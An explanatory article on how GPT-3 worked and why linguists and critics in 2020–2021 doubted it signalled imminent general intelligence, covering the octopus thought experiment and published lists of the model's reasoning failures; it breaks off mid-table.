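# Sceptical Readings of GPT-3 as Evidence Against Imminent General Intelligence, 2020–2021

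## GPT-3 in mid-2020 and the claim that general intelligence was near

GPT-3 is a language model, a system that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. The American laboratory OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and let selected outsiders use it from July. It was then the largest model of its kind, and it could write passable news stories, answer trivia questions and produce simple computer code without separate training for any of these tasks. Some observers took it as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do or learn nearly any intellectual task a person can, was much closer than they had thought. Linguists, cognitive scientists and several leading researchers in deep learning, the branch of AI that produced GPT-3, disagreed. Some held that its fluency hid a lack of understanding. Others argued that it learned far too inefficiently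 or that building bigger versions was the wrong direction.

OpenAI itself connected its work to general intelligence. It began in late 2015 as a non-profit, and one of its goals was to be the first to develop AGI, as Dale (2020) recounts in *GPT-3*.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 works on tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a passage, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities are called parameters, and they start out random. During training, the network processes an enormous body of text in batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. The number of training tokens measures how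 much text the network processes.

Predicting text is harder than it sounds, as Subbiah, one of the model's developers, shows in the slides *GPT-3*. A good predictor has to rate "The cat sat on the mat" above "The cat sats on the mat", which takes grammar, and above the same sentence about a whale, which takes some familiarity with cats and whales. It has to prefer "4" to "5" after "2 + 2 =", and to expect one star rather than five after a remark that a film was terrible. Much of the later argument between the sceptics and their opponents was about whether a network that gets all this right knows anything, or has only absorbed the traces that knowledge leaves in text.

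To produce text, a program picks a token, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At any temperature T above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidates have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 78, 20 and 2. At any setting above 0, the same input can give a good answer on one run and nonsense on the next, so a single brilliant or idiotic reply may not be typical of the model.

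The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, which means that OpenAI had trained it only to continue text, with no later training in answering questions or following instructions. This made it awkward to steer. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report that when they supplied the first sentence of a news story, the model often continued it as if it were a tweet, adding replies. They got news stories by placing three finished articles before the new headline. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, in which the input includes a few solved examples and the model continues the pattern.

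An example in Subbiah's slides gives GPT-3 an instruction to unscramble letters into a word, followed by solved lines such as "elapac = palace" and a final, unfinished line, "tdaeef =". GPT-3 computes what is likely to come next. In ordinary text, almost anything could follow an equals sign, but after the solved lines the most likely continuation is an English word with the same letters. If the model has picked up the pattern, it gives the tokens of "defeat" a high probability, the program appends them, and a line break ends the answer. None of the model's parameters change, so the model is the same for the next user's prompt.

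Examples in the prompt can greatly improve GPT-3's performance. In one of Brown and colleagues' word puzzles, the model has to remove stray punctuation from between the letters of a word. GPT-3 solved 8 per cent of these with an instruction alone, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with a hundred. With reversed words, it stayed below 1 per cent however many examples it had. Such puzzles are harder for GPT-3 than they look because it receives text as tokens rather than individual letters.

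### What OpenAI reported and what it conceded

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. About 60 per cent of that text came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22 per cent from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and most of the rest from books, with a little from Wikipedia. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words. Its predecessor GPT-2, from February 2019, had nearly the same design but 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes of training text, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3.

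GPT-3 could do much more from a prompt than GPT-2. GPT-2 had scored 4 per cent on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, while GPT-3 scored 15 per cent without examples in the prompt and 30 per cent with them. With examples, GPT-3 scored 71 per cent on TriviaQA, another such test, and beat systems that other researchers had trained specially for it. Brown and colleagues also gave about 80 Americans short news articles, some written by people and some by GPT-3, and asked which were which. The participants were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They were right 86 per cent of the time when a deliberately bad model wrote the machine articles.

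OpenAI had trained eight sizes of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, so it could see how ability changed with size. Average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with size, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability to work from a few examples as mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion in which experts found it remarkable that more parameters and more text had been enough to produce this ability. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

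Brown and colleagues were less enthusiastic about GPT-3 than many of their readers. Their section on limitations covered much of what critics would say over the next year. GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence over long passages. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. It did little better than chance on some tasks that require comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences or whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues suspected that part of the trouble came from the model's design, which processes text in one direction only.

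They also had doubts about the training objective. It gives every token equal weight, and it rewards prediction, whereas a useful assistant might have to pursue goals. It also gives the model no contact with images or physical things. They concluded that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that other methods would probably have to supplement it, such as learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or adding images. They conceded that GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. They could not tell whether the model learns a new task from the examples in a prompt or recognises one from its training. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data, though they judged the effect on most scores to be small.

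So the critics often repeated what the developers had already written. That doesn't make the criticism wrong. Hardly anyone disputed that GPT-3 failed in these ways, but people disagreed about whether the failures were ordinary defects of an early system or signs of a problem that no larger version would fix.

### The reaction of July 2020

The GPT-3 paper attracted little attention. The excitement came in July, when OpenAI opened a private test and developers began posting what they had made. MIT Technology Review collected some of the results in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. The developer Arram Sabeti had used GPT-3 to write songs, press releases and technical manuals. The artist Mario Klingemann had given it a title, the name of the humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It", and received a pastiche about Twitter. Sharif Shameem, a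 web developer, described page layouts in plain English and got working code. The veteran games programmer John Carmack admitted to "a slight shiver". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much", adding that the system made silly mistakes and was only an early glimpse of what AI would do.

The demonstrations were weak evidence because people chose which ones to show. Dale points out that many of the impressive texts were the best of several attempts at the same prompt. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and experienced user, estimated that it took about five samples to get one piece of fiction worth showing, down from a hundred with GPT-2. That was real progress, but it still meant discarding about four samples in five. Access was also uneven. Synced (2020) reported that the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, had repeatedly asked for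 access without success.

The claim that general intelligence was near appeared mostly in blogs and forums. A reader's email in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (2020) proposed two rough criteria for AGI, passing the Turing test (conversing like a person) and solving general problems. The writer thought GPT-3 met preliminary versions of both and could imagine future textbooks dating "preliminary AGI" to 2020 or 2021, having earlier expected it in 20 to 50 years. In the comments on *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant went from expecting even odds of human-level AGI within 40 years to expecting them within 10. Another was alarmed at first but retracted this because GPT-3 was about what GPT-2 should have led people to expect. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, the machine learning researcher Andy Jones predicted that GPT-3 would prompt projects a hundred times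 larger within months, but no company had announced one nine months later.

Irpan (2020), another machine learning researcher, made a more careful revision in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defining AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. Irpan moved the date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI from 2050 to 2045, and the date for a 10 per cent chance from 2045 to 2035. The reasons included GPT-3, better research tools and a growing belief that computing power mattered more than new ideas. Irpan admitted that these years came from gut feeling. Even among people impressed by GPT-3, "near" could mean anything from next year to the 2040s.

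Philosophers disagreed just as widely. In July 2020 the philosophy news site Daily Nous published a group of short essays on GPT-3 (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, in *Philosophers On GPT-3*). Its editor later recalled that most readers had not yet heard of the system. David Chalmers, known for his work on consciousness, saw "hints of general intelligence" and a possible "mindless path" to AGI, since training only on the statistics of language had produced glimmers of general ability. He still thought human-level AGI was probably decades away, though closer than before, and left open whether a system without perception or action could understand anything. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, answered that nobody could settle that question without a more precise account of understanding. Carlos Montemayor saw a long and uncertain road ahead, because communication depends on shared attention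 to an environment, which GPT-3 lacked.

Shannon Vallor, the most dismissive, argued that understanding is a sustained labour of building and repairing one's grasp of a shared world, which no single performance can show. An essay by GPT-3 on whether AI can be conscious reversed its position every few sentences. Vallor thought this happened because the model had no position to maintain, and predicted that its next, more powerful version would fail in the same way.

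### The scaling hypothesis and three sceptical claims

The excitement drew on what supporters call the scaling hypothesis, the claim that larger networks, trained on more data with more computing power, will become generally intelligent without fundamentally new ideas. GPT-3 looked like evidence for it because new abilities had appeared even though OpenAI had changed little except the model's size.

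Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* made the fullest case at the time that general intelligence was near. Gwern argued that text records the results of human reasoning, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting text must sooner or later reproduce the reasoning. The early gains are easy: a model learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. The remaining gains are small but hard to achieve. Always picking the right pronoun for "Janelle" instead of guessing lowers a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is the unit of predictive error here), yet any reader would notice the difference. Keeping track of who is dead, or of what a freezer does to ice cream, reduces the average error even less. On this view, the last small gap in error between a model and a human predictor contains most of what people mean by intelligence.

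Prediction had also improved with impressive regularity. The average error, or loss, of OpenAI's models followed the curve

loss ≈ 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the computing power spent on training, in petaflop/s-days (a day's work at a million billion operations a second). GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these units, which gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times as much, the formula gives 1.24. What would a model with that loss be able to do? Gwern's answer was "I don't know", and nobody else seemed to know either. The curve predicts error and says nothing about which abilities arrive at which point. Gwern listed other ways in which the hypothesis might have failed: the hard cases might be too rare in any existing body of text to teach anything, or abstraction might need a different kind of network.

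Sceptics disputed different parts of this picture, and three of their claims are easily confused. The first is that GPT-3 did not understand the text it processed, the second is that larger models of the same kind never would, and the third is that general intelligence was therefore far off. The second does not follow from the first, because a larger model may acquire what a smaller one lacks. The third does not follow from the second, because scale combined with some addition may succeed within a few years even if scale alone fails. Brown and colleagues had already named candidates for that addition. And if AGI means doing nearly all economically valuable work, as it did for Irpan, a system might reach it without understanding in any sense that would satisfy Vallor.

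The critics held different positions. Vallor held that GPT-3 lacked understanding and that scale would not supply it, but allowed that some other mechanism could, and gave no date. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that the system did not understand what it was talking about and that training on much more data had not fixed its basic flaws. Chalmers was not sceptical about the direction of progress, but thought AGI was probably decades away. A reader commenting on the philosophers' essays recommended a newly published linguistics paper, which argued that a model that learns from raw text alone will not fully understand language, however well GPT-3 performed.

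## July 2020: the argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

The linguistics paper this reader recommended was *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Koller, who studies language technology at Saarland University, presented it in July 2020 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They were responding to claims by researchers and journalists that recent language models could "understand" or "comprehend" text. The paper's main examples were GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words.

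Bender and Koller argued that no system that learns only by predicting text can learn meaning, even in principle, whatever its size or design. They did not discuss GPT-3, but their conclusion applies to it. If they were right, making GPT-3 larger would not help it learn meaning. They did not predict when general intelligence would arrive, and they allowed that large language models might become important parts of a system that does understand language.

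### Form, intent and meaning

Form, in their usage, is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning connects form with something outside language. People speak for a purpose, perhaps to pass on a fact, to get someone to open a window or simply to be sociable. Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of intents, meaning is the relation

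M ⊆ E × I

Here E × I contains every pairing of an expression with an intent. M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. "It's cold in here" belongs to at least two such pairs, since a speaker may want to report the temperature or get someone to close the window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The intent can also concern things that aren't physical, such as a bank account, a file system or a world the speaker has made up.

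Conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every context, lies between the two. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs a language's expressions with their conventional meanings, where S is the set of those meanings. A listener works out the conventional meaning, then uses knowledge of the speaker and the situation to infer the intent. For example, someone who hears that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon" has to infer a pose with one hand inside the coat. Conventional meanings are also connected to things outside language, because there must be a way to interpret them, such as checking whether a sentence is true of a given world.

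Meaning pairs expressions with things that are not language. A language model's training data contain only the expressions, the e of each pair (e, i). Bender and Koller hold that such data carry too little signal for a learner to recover M, or even C. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more expressions.

A simple example makes the argument plausible. Suppose a language has one word for the sun and one for the moon, and its speakers use both equally often and in exactly the same kinds of sentence. No amount of text would be enough to work out which word means the sun. In English, though, "sun" and "moon" appear in very different contexts, and much of the later dispute was about how much meaning a learner can infer from such differences.

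### An octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English at first and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately, and it notices that certain words occur in similar contexts. The octopus then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

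O may pass for B as long as A only wants to chat. Replies to small talk have to be friendly and coherent, but they need not depend on anything happening on the islands. Bender and Koller therefore accept that a system can be a convincing chatbot without having learned meaning.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks about B's experiences with it. O cannot connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object. But it may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B used to answer with "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may be satisfied with this. Bender and Koller use this case to show how much the listener contributes. A finds meaning in the reply because A assumes that a person with intentions wrote it.

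Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Unlike praise, a helpful answer has to relate the words to real sticks and a real bear, and Bender and Koller conclude that O would fail to give one. The example turns a claim about meaning into a prediction about behaviour. But designing a weapon takes reasoning and inventiveness as well as knowledge of what "stick" refers to, and many fluent speakers of English would have no good advice either.

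Bender and Koller recognised the problem and added two narrower cases. In one, a language model of any type trains for any length of time on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It sees no compiler and no program's inputs or outputs. It must then run a program and give its output. The meaning of a program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, so the task doesn't require the model to guess a speaker's state of mind or be creative.

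In the other case, the system learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing links the two. It then has to answer questions such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" This shows that a learner needs some connection between images and words, not just access to both. Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and take this as support for their view. The tests are plainly unfair, they argue, because everyone can see what the training data lack. They add that children learn language by interacting with people who attend to the same things, rather than from form alone.

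### How this differs from the Chinese Room

The octopus thought experiment resembles John Searle's Chinese Room from 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. The answers look like those of someone who understands Chinese, but Searle holds that nothing in the room understands it. Because he assumes perfect performance and still denies that it amounts to understanding, no test result could count against his claim.

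Bender and Koller ask where the rules in Searle's Chinese room would come from. They argue that if the process that builds a system has access only to form, the system will not perform perfectly, and "a sufficiently sensitive test" will expose it. Their position is bolder than Searle's because a good enough performance by a text-only model would count against it.

Bender and Koller owe more to Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990. Harnad pointed out that someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn what Chinese words mean from a Chinese dictionary, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Bender and Koller extend the point to machines trained on vast amounts of text. It does not automatically carry over, because a dictionary gives only a definition or two for each word, whereas a large body of text records millions of uses, influenced by what was going on around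 the people who used it.

### The bear and the sum, tried on GPT-2 and GPT-3

In December 2019, Bender and Koller gave the octopus's problem to a public version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest GPT-2. In their prompt, a man named Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and he has only some sticks, and a survivalist begins to answer. They printed the first five continuations without choosing among them. In one, the survivalist told Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Another told him to put the sticks over his head, after which his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. A third included the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news report about a grizzly at a medical centre. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to "hug it and die".

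Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system that learns only to predict text.

OpenAI had already published contrary evidence in May. It gave GPT-3 2,000 random problems of each type, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with solved examples in the prompt. Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the numbers:

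| Digits in each number (at most) | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also solved 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications. Its accuracy on four-digit addition rose from 4 per cent with no examples to 14 per cent with one and about 25 per cent with the full set. Size mattered even more. The next-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10 per cent of the other arithmetic problems. A model with 774 million parameters was therefore a poor guide to what text prediction can achieve.

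To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, OpenAI searched the training data for the three-digit problems in its test and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from a failure to carry a 1, which suggests that GPT-3 was miscalculating rather than misremembering. On the other hand, someone who has mastered the school method for addition can apply it to five digits as well as to three, if more slowly. GPT-3's results fall somewhere between what memorised sums and a general rule would produce.

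GPT-3's correct sums are awkward for Bender and Koller because they had chosen arithmetic as an example of an external world to which a reader has to connect language. They could answer that GPT-3 produced the sums without grasping what numbers are, but in that case GPT-2's inability to add would not show that it lacked meaning.

Gwern tried both prompts on GPT-3, and *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) describes the results. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, produced reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Julian Michael, a researcher in natural language processing who followed the debate at the conference, was not much impressed by the advice. The training data almost certainly contained official guidance on bears, so GPT-3 may have approximately recalled it, whereas the prompt was meant to test how a speaker copes with a new situation. A model that needs a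 carefully designed prompt would also be of little help in an emergency.

Michael was equally critical of the GPT-2 trials. The octopus is trained to predict B's replies and then has to produce them, so its training matches its test. GPT-2, however, was trained to continue web pages, where a character may well get a sum wrong, and where people write "pigs fly" more readily than "pigs walk" because nobody needs to be told that pigs walk. A model can therefore give a plausible but false continuation even if it has what it needs to give the true answer. The trials show only that GPT-2 did not answer correctly when prompted in this way, and Bender and Koller drew a stronger conclusion from them.

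Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti reported in 2020 that GPT-3 had failed tests of mathematics, semantics and ethics, and they called any reading of it as the beginning of general intelligence "merely uninformed science fiction". *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to their paper, objects that all three tests have flaws and that the mathematics test was aimed at a known weakness in calculation. OpenAI's figures support the complaint about the mathematics test, since changing only the number of digits in the questions can move GPT-3's score from near 100 per cent to near 10 per cent. A failure at hard sums is therefore little evidence about whether GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence.

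### The exceptions

Bender and Koller list several kinds of data to which their thesis does not apply. A system trained on text together with photographs or other perceptual data can conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. So can a system trained on recorded conversations that include signs of whether the listener understood. The thesis therefore applies clearly to the GPT-3 of 2020, but much less clearly to later systems whose developers added images or human ratings.

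They also exempt certain labelled data. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and a label such as "entailed", meaning that the second follows from the first. The label is text, but the data set's creators have declared that it stands for a relation between meanings. Bender and Koller make a similar allowance for "tl;dr", which internet users put before a summary and researchers used to make GPT-2 summarise. They write that, depending on one's perspective, a model that responds correctly to such cues has either learned to find instances of the relation without understanding the text, or received a training signal that goes beyond pure form.

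The exception for unit tests weakens the argument most. Programmers use these short pieces of code to check their work, and each one specifies what result another piece of code should give. Java code on GitHub contains many of them. Bender and Koller grant that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if the learner's developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them.

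Michael doubts that the model would need any such equipment. Suppose it has to predict what follows the text "assertEquals(f(x), " in a program. The next item is usually the value of f for the input x. To predict that value well, the model has to work out what f does, but it doesn't need to be told what a unit test is. Other clues are less direct. For example, programmers almost always pick out items in a list with whole numbers that fall within the list's length, which constrains what the arithmetic operations in the code can mean.

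If so, the Java example undermines the argument it was meant to support, because the data it describes already contain inputs and outputs as text. Ordinary text also has counterparts to unit tests, such as the many sums followed by their answers in web pages and textbooks, which may be how GPT-3 learned to add. This point is harder to extend to coconuts, because text can include both a sum and its correct answer but can only describe a coconut.

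Bender and Koller come closest to naming a result that would refute them when they discuss translation. Researchers had built systems that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as those that learn from human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. That is possible, but anyone could say the same after any success, and each time understanding would explain fewer abilities.

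### How much meaning text can carry

Most critics attacked the step from "the data contain only expressions" to "the data carry too little signal". Researchers often infer things that are absent from their data. Michael gives the example of a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves between unseen states that produce visible outputs. An algorithm can sometimes recover the states from the outputs alone. It cannot identify what the states correspond to in reality, but matching them up takes far less information than learning the whole model. Graham Neubig, a researcher in the conference's online chat, suggested that text might work similarly, so that a model could learn most of the structure of meaning and need only a little grounding to connect it with the world. Michael cautions that the algorithm starts from the very strong assumption that a system of this kind produced the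 data, while a language model has no assumption that specific about the world.

In Michael's version of the story, the octopus has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but not what any of the words refer to. It follows the cable ashore, where A shows it what "light", "dark", "warm" and the other end points look like. It can then pick out lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael says the octopus learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater, and partly on land".

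Bender largely accepted the point in the chat. Bender wrote that the patterns of language contain a lot of information, so a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle combine it with those patterns and get a long way. This leaves the narrower thesis that text cannot supply the toehold. The interesting question is then how big the toehold has to be, and neither side had an answer in 2020. Some participants thought very general built-in expectations might be enough, for instance that texts tend to describe events in the order they happened.

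Guerzhoy (2024) goes further in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a short paper on teaching the debate to undergraduates. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to astronomers, who also began with patterns they did not understand and could not touch or move the planets they watched. For centuries they fitted their observations with the wrong theory, in which everything circled the Earth, and Copernicus's first models predicted the data less well than the best of the old ones. A preference for simple theories can nevertheless help to pick out the right one. The octopus might likewise consider many theories of what happens above the sea and settle on the simplest that explains the messages. Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why this should be impossible, and thinks Bender and Koller went wrong about arithmetic because they overlooked such preferences in the learner.

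The comparison with astronomers only partly supports the critics, because astronomers could see the planets and already knew what it was for an object to move. The octopus would have to work out the idea of an object from telegraph signals. Even a perfect theory might give it only the structure of the world above, like a map without place names. Because the octopus only listens, it may also be unable to tell causes from correlations. Michael points out that its predictions could then fail if circumstances changed, for example if bears became common. Astronomers have the same handicap, but a person on the island can poke things and see what happens.

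### Is the failure one of principle?

The octopus story is persuasive partly because the messages cover so few subjects, although Bender and Koller insist that the amount of text is irrelevant, since the octopus can listen for as long as it wants. Two castaways who write about their daily lives may never mention bears, whereas GPT-3's training data covered bears, weapons and much else. Someone who shares the intuition that the octopus would be helpless may be responding to the narrow range of what it reads.

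Bender and Koller also argue that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That is true of a learner that can only memorise, but one that finds a general pattern doesn't need an infinite list. GPT-3 could do three-digit sums even though almost none of them turned up in a search of its training data, which suggests that text prediction can produce at least some general patterns.

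It is hard to say what would settle the matter. Bender wrote in the chat that the point was what O's input lacks, not whether O could fool A. Koller, however, agreed with a participant who took the thesis to be about behaviour, and added that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had seen only form. Michael observes that Koller's claim means only that the system will fail some test, which no number of passed tests can refute. Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, which were supposed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. Morgenstern replied, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was". By 2020 such systems scored over 90 per cent, and researchers had found flaws that made the puzzles easier than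 intended. Morgenstern's answer was fair in that case, but a sceptic who gives the same answer whenever a system passes a test is no longer learning from evidence.

### What the definition decides

Amanda Askell had asked for a more precise account of understanding, and Bender and Koller offered one. They define understanding as getting from an expression to the speaker's intent. This definition does not by itself settle whether a model can learn to understand from text, since a system might conceivably recover a speaker's intent without having any intentions of its own. The answer still depends on the model and the text.

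Bender and Koller consider the objection that neural networks contain internal representations that capture, for instance, which words are similar in meaning. They answer that these representations are not conventional meanings, because they lack interpretations, and not intents, because they are not enough to build a coconut catapult. The remark about the catapult concerns what a system can do, so later evidence could prove it wrong. But if, as the remark about interpretations suggests, internal structure counts as meaning only once something outside language has been attached to it, then no discovery about the structure itself could show that a text-only model had learned meaning. Bender said as much in calling it a "category error" to credit a system that has seen only form with an understanding of meaning.

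*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) disputes that connecting words with the world is the only route to meaning. It accepts that enough data and parameters could, in theory, produce a system whose messages nobody could tell from a person's, but doubts that scale alone is a realistic way to get there. This position is more modest than Bender and Koller's, and GPT-3's arithmetic is much weaker evidence against it.

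There is also a practical case for keeping their distinction. Michael notes that a language model that seems to store facts may equally be storing common beliefs, school lessons or news reports. These mostly agree with the facts, but not always, and training a model to predict text does not reward truth in itself. Anyone who wants true answers has to supply an outside standard. This argument does not depend on a theory of meaning, and it describes a weakness that GPT-3's users were already encountering.

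On general intelligence, Bender and Koller advised asking whether researchers were "climbing the right hill". Their field had moved from hand-written grammars to statistics, then to neural networks. Each generation made steady progress until it met problems its methods could not solve, and they thought this could happen again. The time needed to change direction depends on how much of meaning text leaves out. Jesse Dunietz, another participant in the chat, called this "the important question" and asked how much grounding could come from a very small toehold, a mass of text and very clever statistics.

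## Summer 2020: lists of GPT-3's reasoning failures

Several people with access to GPT-3 asked it questions and published lists of its mistakes. Readers shared these lists as proof that the model did not understand what it wrote. One of the first came from a software engineer who was rather impressed by GPT-3.

Kevin Lacker got access to GPT-3 in July 2020 and wondered how close it was to passing a Turing test. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) used OpenAI's suggested question-and-answer prompt, which contained five factual questions with correct answers, such as who won the World Series in 1995. Lacker added new questions after these. GPT-3 answered that a giraffe has two eyes and that a dog might be in a bad mood because it is hungry or hot. Lacker wrote that such a conversation would have seemed human ten years earlier.

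Lacker suspected that some web page states how many eyes a giraffe has, and so looked for facts too dull for anyone to write down. GPT-3 correctly identified the heavier of two objects in four pairs out of five, but said that a pencil was heavier than a toaster. It did worse on questions that nobody would ask. It answered that a foot has two eyes, the sun has one, there are three bonks in a quoit, and it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it said yes. It also named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600, which Lacker thought was in a sense a good guess.

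GPT-3 also had trouble with sequences of steps. It wrote a correct line of code for reversing a list, but when Lacker asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers, it put them in the wrong order. When asked what was left in a box of two shoes and a pencil after someone took out one shoe, it answered that a shoe was left, omitting the pencil.

Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was "quite impressive in some areas, and still clearly subhuman in others". But a commenter on the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that Marginal Revolution, Technology Review and Wired had all linked to Lacker's post as proof that the model was inherently stupid.

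### Letting the model object

Lacker had warned that GPT-3's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and that his prompt contained no nonsense questions. Its five questions all had confident answers, which made a text predictor likely to answer the next question too, even if it was nonsense. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that the prompt has to establish what the AI in the conversation can and cannot do, because GPT-3 is "not trying to be right". GPT-3 began to object to nonsense questions after Cammarata added two examples of them and an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and meets nonsense with "yo be real".

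*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes how Arram Sabeti, the developer who had used GPT-3 to write songs and manuals, tested whether Cammarata had just been lucky. With Cammarata's prompt, the answer about bonks had a 36 per cent probability of starting with the token "yo". The next most likely token was "A", at 17.5 per cent, which led to "A quoit has two bonks." GPT-3 therefore always objects to this question at temperature 0, but would object only about a third of the time at temperature 1.

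Sabeti wrote a longer prompt, set the temperature to 0 and tried 51 new questions. GPT-3 flagged 14 of the 15 nonsense questions, missing only one, about the volume of a square. It accepted 29 of the 36 sensible ones, and five of the seven it rejected were questions nobody could answer, such as what Larry Page's email password is. This is much better than Lacker's result, and Sabeti got it by changing only the prompt.

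GPT-3's answers depended on the examples in the prompt, though. At first it labelled "How does a computer hard drive work?" nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's questions beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, and got a correct answer, which is counted in the score of 29. In a further test, not counted in the score, Sabeti rewrote the prompt's nonsense examples as eight similar but sensible questions. GPT-3 labelled six of them nonsense, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It had apparently learned partly what nonsense is and partly which words had appeared in the examples.

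Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that prompts of this kind teach GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones. Davis tested this on the June 2022 version of GPT-3, with a prompt that also allowed "I don't know". The model answered "yo be real" to two odd but meaningful questions: whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco. On a very small sample, Davis judged the sorting better than chance but "certainly not reliable".

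So GPT-3 had some ability to tell sense from nonsense, and the nonsense answers Lacker got from it show that it did not use that ability unless the prompt called for it. Even then, it used the ability unevenly.

### The 157 runs

The best-known list came from Davis and Gary Marcus. In their August 2020 article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, they asked whether the model was an important step towards general intelligence and answered, "We doubt it." OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. The article included six failures. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports all 157 runs. In each run, GPT-3 was given one of about 80 short, unfinished stories to continue. Marcus and Davis graded the continuations themselves and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

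Most stories ran twice, once at temperature 0 and once at settings that Summers-Stay preferred. These had a temperature of 0.7, excluded the least probable tokens and made tokens less likely if they had already appeared. Counted separately, the two sets of runs look quite different:

| Setting | Runs | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
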